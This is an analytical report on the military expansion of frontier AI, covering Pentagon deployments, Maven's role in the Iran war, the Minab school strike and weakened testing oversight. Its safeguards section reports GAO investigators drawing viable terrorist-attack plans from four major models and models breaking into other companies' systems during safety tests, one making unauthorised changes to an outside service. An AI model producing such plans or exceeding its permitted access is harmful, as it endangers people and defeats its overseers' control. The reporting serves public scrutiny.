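# Whether governments or companies can stop the military expansion of frontier AI

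## Background and the argument in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples in 2026 are the models behind Claude (made by Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI, now part of SpaceX). Each is essentially a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and can summarise, translate, write software or work through a series of steps when a user asks in ordinary words. The US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and the Department of War by the current administration) now uses such models in planning, intelligence work and choosing targets. Many observers believe that no government or company is restraining this use, and some doubt that anyone could.

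Armed forces used AI long before frontier models existed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast the older, narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video is narrow. The Pentagon has used this kind of machine vision in targeting since 2021, according to Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, and language models came later. The difference matters for testing because an engineer can check a vehicle detector against a few thousand labelled pictures of vehicles, but nobody can list in advance everything a staff officer will ask of a chatbot.

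The simplest way for a military user to work with a model is through a chat tool, typing a question and reading the answer much as a civilian would. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform built to offer generative models to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

A model can also be built into a contractor's product, where the user may hardly notice it. The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff find and rank targets. US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this produced roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The British Ministry of Defence also gets Anthropic's models mainly through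 Palantir, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

Either kind of tool may run on an ordinary office network or on a classified one. In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on such networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Once a model is inside a classified workflow, its maker has no practical way to audit what users do with it. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* gives this as a reason not to trust the word "lawful".

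### Recommending a target and attacking it

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions or targets, but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Suppose an army is hunting for a missile launcher. Decision-support software might compare satellite pictures with intercepted signals, flag a location, give it a priority and suggest which aircraft could strike it. An officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion. An autonomous weapon sent to the same area would find the launcher with its own sensors and fire. Autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model or any new technology. Since the 1970s, warships have carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles using criteria the crew sets beforehand.

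The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is blurred in practice. The philosopher Peter Asaro, speaking to Scientific American, pointed to Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which reportedly use AI to generate massive lists of targets for a human operator to approve before a strike. These are decision-support systems because a person still decides, but whether that approval is a meaningful check depends on how much time the operator has and what other information they can see.

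The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack regardless of the software used to plan it. It rests on three rules. Distinction requires the attacker to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What counts as feasible can change, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes an extra precaution possible, the law can require more of the army that has it. Commanders assess proportionality separately for each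 strike. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, objects that a thousand individually lawful strikes in a day may add up to a civilian toll that the law has no way to measure.

### The argument

The case for thinking that the expansion is beyond control runs as follows.

1. Deployment runs ahead of safeguards.
2. No government is restraining it.
3. No company can restrain it alone.
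4. So nobody can stop it.

In this report, a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct harmful use or failure of a deployed model. It can be in the model, the contract, the organisation or the law. The steps of the argument come mostly from different writers, several of whom would reject the conclusion.

Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, argue the first premise at length. They write that developers mostly test models on static benchmarks, which reveal little about tired people in a chain of command who have seconds to judge an output. They want states to test the model together with its data, interface, operators and tempo. Kane and Chaudhry welcome faster adoption but reach a similar verdict. They object that the Pentagon set itself 30 days to field each new frontier model without building the evaluation capacity to match.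 The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing civilian harm. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pattern also appears outside the United States. India fielded Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*.

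Rosen writes that the United States is deploying frontier AI in war and intelligence without the statutory frameworks that such high stakes require. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that the real decisions are made in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures or international forums. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed the outcome documents of the 2023 and 2024 summits on responsible military AI, but only thirty-five endorsed the 2026 text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's new government has "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions.

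The third premise is that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another will probably step in, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) puts it. In a recent case, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI all initially banned military use of their models and later dropped the bans, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

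Few of these writers conclude that nobody can stop the military expansion of frontier AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) comes close, warning that integration and institutional entrenchment make reversal difficult and that time for governance is running out. Hill and Gerras go further in *Beyond Belief* (2024), an essay for the US Army War College, arguing from history that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting the development of terrible weapons. Hehir argues for the first two premises but uses them to call for binding rules while there is still time.

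The fourth step does not strictly follow from the first three. Premise 2 describes what governments are doing now, but a government that chooses not to restrain its forces today may still be able to restrain them next year. The word "alone" in Premise 3 leaves open the possibility that several companies could refuse together, or that one company could refuse with the backing of a court or a legislature. Premise 1 gives a reason to want restraint, but it does not bear on whether restraint is possible unless armed forces come to depend on the systems before the safeguards arrive, which is the entrenchment that the Global Challenges Foundation fears. The conclusion therefore also requires that rivalry between states keeps every government from changing course and that rivalry between suppliers keeps companies from acting together.

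Some people put their hope in a company's red lines, the uses it says it will not permit whatever the customer offers or threatens. In February 2026 Anthropic held to two of them, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from defence systems on security grounds. Just Security argued days before the break that the scarcity of frontier models gives their makers leverage, provided that they use it collectively. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees at the two companies had asked their employers to do so; Fortune (2026) later counted nearly 900 signatures. *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), puts more weight on example, arguing that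 one developer's decisions inevitably influence the others and could set a precedent. Shoker and Dorsey argue that red lines about fully autonomous weapons set "a remarkably low bar" because they do not cover the decision-support tools that the same companies are helping to build today.

### Stopping, slowing and shaping

Much of the disagreement over whether governments are restraining military AI comes from using "restrain" to mean three different things. It can mean ending a military use of AI (stopping it), delaying it (slowing it), or changing the conditions under which it happens (shaping it).

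The US military has stopped using an automated system in the middle of a war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, with humans "in the loop" both times. After the second loss, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Paul Scharre recounts this in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and attributes the decision to a collapse of trust in the system.

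Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is an example of slowing, though newspaper readers sometimes take it for a ban. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Hendrix (2026) in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that the department has not banned fully autonomous weapons but has set up a process in which senior leaders review them and may approve them. Weapons that pass arrive later because of the review.

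The clearest recent case of shaping is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. He also required that the systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them, and kept commanders accountable for lawful use.

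Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "restraining" means. If it means stopping, the memorandum supports the premise, because apart from banning censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, Trump ended no use and pressed for more of nearly all of them. If it means shaping, the premise is false, because a government is setting conditions. Whether the conditions will be effective is a separate dispute. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the language on rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry object that the president made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it, although he did assign the drafting of test methods to the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. A government can also shape military use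 by loosening restraints. Trump told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify a system on which troops depend without the government's approval, which takes a means of restraint away from suppliers.

Delay needs the same care, because much of it is accidental. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the armed forces must overcome. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Such delay slows the expansion, but nobody chose it as restraint, and better management could end it.

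### Why many officials do not want it stopped

Many officials would ask why anyone should want to stop this expansion. They argue first that the military must move quickly. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, when the department published its AI strategy in January 2026. Rosen quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. Officials also expect AI to save lives on their own side. Trump's memorandum opens with the protection of American troops and with precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. It then alleges that rivals field autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

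Scharre shares part of this outlook, but not its impatience with rules. He expects massive drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders and push their commanders towards more autonomy, and he wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. But he calls it a fallacy that ethics policies hold adoption back. He blames rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and he wants work on assuring that AI systems are trustworthy to catch up.

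## What armed forces have deployed

When people say that an army has "deployed" a frontier model, they may mean that staff have access to it, that staff use it for real work, or that staff rely on it, so that the work would suffer without it. A signed contract is enough to prove access. Proving use requires an account of what people did with the model. Reliance is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing how the same work would go without the model.

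This difference affects how easily the expansion can be stopped. A defence secretary can switch off a chatbot that staff have only tried, and few people will miss it. Switching off a targeting tool during a war is far more disruptive, especially if the department has already scrapped the software it replaced.

### Contracts and logins

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four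 contracts also provide for the company and the department to share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies the effect of big data and machine learning on war, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

The $200 million is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may have spent much less. A prototype contract also does not establish that any unit used the result. Biddle, however, writes that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on classified networks.

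GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and all the main service branches have since adopted it as their preferred general AI system. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 set a 30-day target for making each new frontier model available, but access has sometimes been slow. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the tool went live nearly seven months later, on 31 August. The delay isn't a straightforward breach of the target, because adding a new supplier to a government network takes more work than updating a model that is already there. ChatGPT on the platform handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. Grok joined at the same time as ChatGPT, as Vincent (2026) reported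 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

The eight agreements of 1 May 2026 concern classified networks. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Reflection make models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle rent out the computers that models run on, and Nvidia designs the chips. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these companies, too, promised access, saying they would put their technology on those networks "in the near term". In late September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, still described spreading frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks, and into special access programmes, which restrict access even further, as a future step.

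Mazol also gave the clearest count of users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By that count, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day.

Other counts do not fit easily with this one:

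- Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, put the number of *daily* users at 1.5 million in June. That is three times Mazol's later figure for near-daily use, and it probably confuses people who have ever logged in with people who log in each day.
- Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had the total at almost 1.7 million by the start of July, so Mazol may have been repeating a number nearly three months old.
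- Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cites a top official for a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. An out-of-date total would explain the mismatch.
- OpenAI's February announcement describes the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Three million is the size of the whole workforce, which makes this a count of access.

### What staff do with GenAI.mil

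Some of the use is clerical. Pentagon officials have boasted of producing reports to Congress with the platform (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). One official, quoted anonymously in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), has told staff not to bring in any product that they haven't run through AI at least once, reasoning that working with AI is a skill people need to practise. That may be sensible management, but when a boss orders staff to use a tool, their use of it is little evidence that the work improved, let alone that it would suffer without the tool.

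Another official gave Vincent a much less flattering account and warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey". The official, who pays privately for Claude, claims to finish in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil," the official said. "I can't build agents." An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another without a person typing them. Without one, a user can paste an email into the chatbot but can't have the chatbot work inside the inbox. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as opening files or running other programs.

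The complaint is hard to reconcile with the official record. Harper reports that, according to a senior official, the workforce had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by the spring. In July the platform's task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build more. Permissions may differ between offices. People may also be using "agent" for both a chatbot with a page of saved instructions and a program that can act in other software, which is much harder to make. One anonymous official's account cannot establish what is true for 3 million people, and the twelvefold time saving is a personal estimate. Still, the account is a good reason not to assume that 100,000 agents means software now does 100,000 jobs.

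Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there is not enough computing power. He wants staff to lower running costs by choosing models that fit the task. Like Steckler's bottlenecks, the shortage delays military use of AI by accident.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

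The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military work, at first mainly to analyse drone video. The system now uses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus. Suppose, for example, that the target is an air-defence radar mounted on a truck and hidden near a village. In simplified form, software of this kind works as follows.

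1. **Collection.** A drone films the area, a satellite photographs it, and a receiver picks up the radar's signal. Older intelligence reports about the village are already in the database.
2. **Detection.** Machine-vision software scans the images for shapes like those in its training pictures. It marks the truck and records a position, a time and a score for how well the shape matches. This is narrow AI, not a frontier model.
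3. **Fusion.** The system compares records from different sources. If the signal came from the same field at about the same time as the picture, it links the two and shows them as one object on a map.
4. **Summary and ranking.** This is where a language model can help. An officer asks in ordinary words for everything known about the site. The software retrieves the matching records and passes them to the model, which writes a summary or ranks the truck against other candidates by criteria that the officer has set.
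5. **Proposal.** Staff turn the candidate into a proposed target, with a location, a justification, a priority and perhaps a suggested weapon. A person then accepts or rejects it.

The language model's exact duties in the fourth step are the least certain part of this outline, because officials tend to praise Maven as a whole. The model cannot observe the village and works only from the records that the software gives it. If the newest record on a building is ten years old, the summary will be ten years out of date, however fluent it sounds, so a person or another piece of software has to check the date.

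There is much stronger evidence that the military relies on Maven than that it relies on GenAI.mil. Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the AI chief's plans for Maven, reports that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its licence again from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

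In 2025 the Defense Department raised the ceiling of the Maven contract to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a settled place in the budget instead of funding it as an experiment. A later defense secretary could still end Maven, but would have to find another way to do the work of the six, eight or ten older systems it replaced.

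The armed forces therefore rely on Maven, but not necessarily on a frontier model. Maven would presumably still show detections on a map with its language model switched off. It also doesn't depend on one particular model, because by September the Pentagon had long since moved it from Claude to other suppliers' products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, told reporters that the department had earlier made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He wants the Pentagon to have several models, which would make it less dependent on any one company but possibly more dependent on the technology.

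### Venezuela and Iran

The first reported use of a frontier model in a major combat operation came on 3 January 2026, when American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic had made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared for secret information in late 2024, so access is not in doubt, but the claim that the forces used it in the raid rests on the newspaper's reporting. Even if they did, "used Claude" could mean that the model helped to plan the assault or that it translated a few documents. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that language models have many "boring applications" such as translation.

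Anthropic itself seems not to have known whether Claude had played a part. One of its executives asked Palantir, its business partner, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that the executive meant to signal disapproval of any operation.

The evidence is better for the Iran war because officials have spoken on the record. Besides Claude, a government version of Grok ran inside Maven during operations against Iran, according to court filings from June 2026. Stanley said the system supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. At the September conference, he credited Maven with helping American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

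Frontier models were therefore used inside a targeting system during a large war, but how much they contributed is less clear. Stanley's totals cover the whole campaign, and they would be the same whether Grok had ranked every target or had only handled paperwork. A high rate of strikes does not by itself prove that AI made the difference, since the United States ran enormous air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without language models. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar planning teams with and without the model, counting errors as well as speed. Stanley raised a different concern, saying that after striking so many targets so quickly, the department must now find out whether its supply chains could sustain such a war for months or years.

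### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor put the death toll at 156 and independent investigators put it at 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) had put the toll at no fewer than 175.

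A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is the usual standard for such missions and is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. According to the mission's findings, described in a Reuters report carried by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not do enough to verify it. They also failed to update their targeting information and to confirm that the building was still a military objective. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It concluded that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is a graver finding than negligence. It reached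 a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed or wounded 22 civilians.

The American account is incomplete. Turse reported in March that an early Pentagon inquiry blamed a "targeting error" by US forces. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon has since raised the inquiry to a higher level but has not published its findings. CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). When the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum assessed in November whether the attack had broken the law of armed conflict, they still relied on evidence available outside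 the Pentagon (*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026).

Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude, to produce targets that same day, so the school may well have passed through the system. But the mistake the UN mission describes could also have happened without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and officially blamed an outdated map. In Minab, people could have put the building on a target list years before the war. Software could have carried an old record forward without a warning about its age. A model could have moved the site up the list, or summarised the file in a way that made old information look current. The UN findings that Reuters reported do not establish which of these happened, and each would call for a different remedy.

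*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. The developer has relevant experience, but the comment is an interpretation of the strike, not evidence of what caused it.

Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares the date of a record with a fresh satellite picture might well have caught the error in Minab. But Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, with AI taking over some of its work. If both reports are accurate, this is one of the clearest cases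 of reliance on AI in the record, because a command with one analyst left would have to hire and train others before it could drop a faulty tool and go back to checking by hand.

### Israel, Ukraine and Russia

Other armed forces have gone further with narrower AI. Israel's reported target-generating systems are mostly of this kind. Lavender reportedly scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants, and Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Neither task needs a general-purpose model. Israel has also used frontier models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its military had used commercial AI from OpenAI, supplied through Microsoft's cloud service, during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon.

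In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the best-known military AI is narrower still. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch of an attack, so both sides have fitted some drones with machine-vision software that keeps tracking a target after the pilot has chosen it. The software has to run on a small chip aboard a cheap aircraft, where a frontier model would not fit. A drone that only follows a target its pilot selected also does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, though one that can choose a new target after losing the first would.

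So withholding a frontier model gives a company little control over most of these systems. Only governments, or the armed forces using these systems, could restrict Lavender or a drone's guidance chip.

### What secrecy leaves out

Most of what the public knows about American use comes from remarks at industry conferences by officials who support the programme, from their anonymous colleagues, and from documents obtained through lawsuits. Biddle's records include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. Shalev reports that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times about Iran and got no reply.

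Outsiders can therefore count contracts and logins with some confidence, but they cannot follow a single target through Maven. They would need logs showing which records went into the model, what came out, how long an officer looked at it, and what the officer changed. Those logs, if the Pentagon keeps them in that form, are part of classified operations. The rate at which officers reject Maven's proposals is also classified, though it would help a great deal in distinguishing use from reliance. An officer who rejects one proposal in five is probably still checking them, while one who rejects one in five thousand may have excellent software or may have stopped looking. The totals that Stanley and Mazol have given would be the same in either case.

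## What safeguards exist and whether they lag

Preventing a failure, detecting it and correcting it require different safeguards. Suppose an old record wrongly marks a building as military. Software that blocks any proposed target whose newest record is more than a year old would prevent a mistaken strike, and so would an officer with enough time and information to reject the proposal. A log of every proposal based on old records would help an analyst detect the mistake. Withdrawing the faulty software or restoring last month's version would correct the problem before the next strike. Public debate about military AI is mostly about prevention, but a department that adopts software quickly probably needs detection and correction even more.

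### The layers, from the model outwards

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with planning a massacre, but they can loosen this safeguard for a customer. Anthropic said in 2025 that the versions of Claude it builds for national-security agencies refuse less often when they handle classified material. The remaining training stays with the model, even on a classified network. It is not very reliable even in public products. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Refusals also suit armed forces poorly, because their lawful work includes planning attacks.

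A contract can forbid uses that the model would carry out if asked. Both the company and the department must agree to this limit, and the department can press the company to drop it, as it did with Anthropic's red lines. The contract still applies on a classified network, but the company would learn of a breach only from the customer, a leak or a lawsuit.

Technical conditions depend less on trust. If a model runs on computers that its maker controls, the maker can filter requests, keep logs, withdraw a faulty version or close an account. If it runs on government machines, officials control all of this, and the maker needs their permission to see how the model is used. Classified networks give the government more control, as does the approval rule in President Trump's June memorandum, which also lets the department refuse an untested update.

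Several organizations, including the developers, test models before anyone fields them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The armed services test what they buy, and an independent Pentagon office oversees their tests of major weapons. Testers can evaluate models on a classified network if they have clearances and secure rooms. Most of this testing is easy to remove, because the official who wants the system often controls the testers' budget.

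Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. It does not bind the United States, which signed but never ratified it, or Israel, Iran, India or Pakistan. The Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy, which a defence secretary could change.

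Classification does not prevent these reviews, because government lawyers carry them out, but it usually keeps the results from everyone else. Deciding what needs a review is harder. A missile clearly does, but each state decides for itself whether a program that summarises files for the officer choosing the missile's target is a "means or method of warfare" or office software. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat the review when they modify a weapon, which could mean twelve reviews a year for a model that changes every month.

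Incident reporting is the weakest safeguard. When two military aircraft nearly collide, the crews file reports, and safety staff look for patterns across cases. The Pentagon publishes nothing comparable for AI. A Senate committee has proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Until something like it exists, commanders can choose not to record incidents. Classified reports could be shared on a classified network, but only people with access would learn from them.

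AI companies have published at least some of their failures. By August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In Meta's case a contractor had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. The model found a weakness in an outside service and made unauthorised changes there.

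Congress, auditors, inspectors general, courts and journalists provide outside oversight. This oversight is the hardest safeguard to remove because no defence secretary can abolish Congress or its auditors, though officials can withhold information. Some auditors and legislators have clearances and can keep scrutinising a programme after it moves onto a classified network. Outside scrutiny usually begins after a system is already in place.

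### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The office approves the services' test plans and independently judges whether a weapon works in realistic combat conditions.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Department of Defense's operational test and evaluation office. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week and promised savings of more than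 $300 million a year.

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians at work. The order removed 63 to 76 per cent of the civilians, depending on the starting figure. The table below uses GAO's staffing table and the budget figures in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

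| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per civilian post | 3.0 | 5.8, then 3.8 |
| Test office account | $336.1 million (2026) | $112.4 million (2027 request) |
| Share of each $1,000 for research and testing | $1.60 | $0.33 |

If the list still had 265 programmes, the load per person would be higher, at almost six for each of the 45 civilians. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* uses a narrower count, covering only programmes under operational-test oversight, and reports that it fell from 251 to 152 on the day of the new director's confirmation hearing. The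 nominee, Amy Henninger, declined that day to promise to keep honouring congressional requests to oversee particular programmes.

Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee than before, including some outside their expertise. They lost access to the central test database for about two months and had fewer secure rooms for classified work. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a fast track for new weapons. Some staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing. Defense News points out that GAO found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but no confirmed case.

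The cut of two thirds is still a request to Congress, and the budget table gives no reason for it. Hegseth's promised saving of more than $300 million is also hard to reconcile with the accounts, because the whole test account came to $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and would have been left with under $49 million. For 2026, Congress provided about $18 million more than the White House wanted, citing the need to prevent "catastrophic failure", according to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. It also passed a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director's duties, but the much smaller request followed within months. In August, members of the armed services committees protested in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), and complained that the Pentagon had taken the test office's annual reports off its website.

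How far the cuts affect frontier models is less clear. The oversight list in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes the Air Force's new drone wingmen and an Army targeting station built by Palantir, but not Maven. GenAI.mil opened after the date of the list. An unclassified list might omit classified work, but the public evidence suggests that DOT&E was not overseeing Maven and that the cuts therefore did not end independent testing of it. They did weaken the office best placed to begin such testing, which had already started a project on how staff at two North American commands might use large language models.

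### Offices that work to reduce civilian harm

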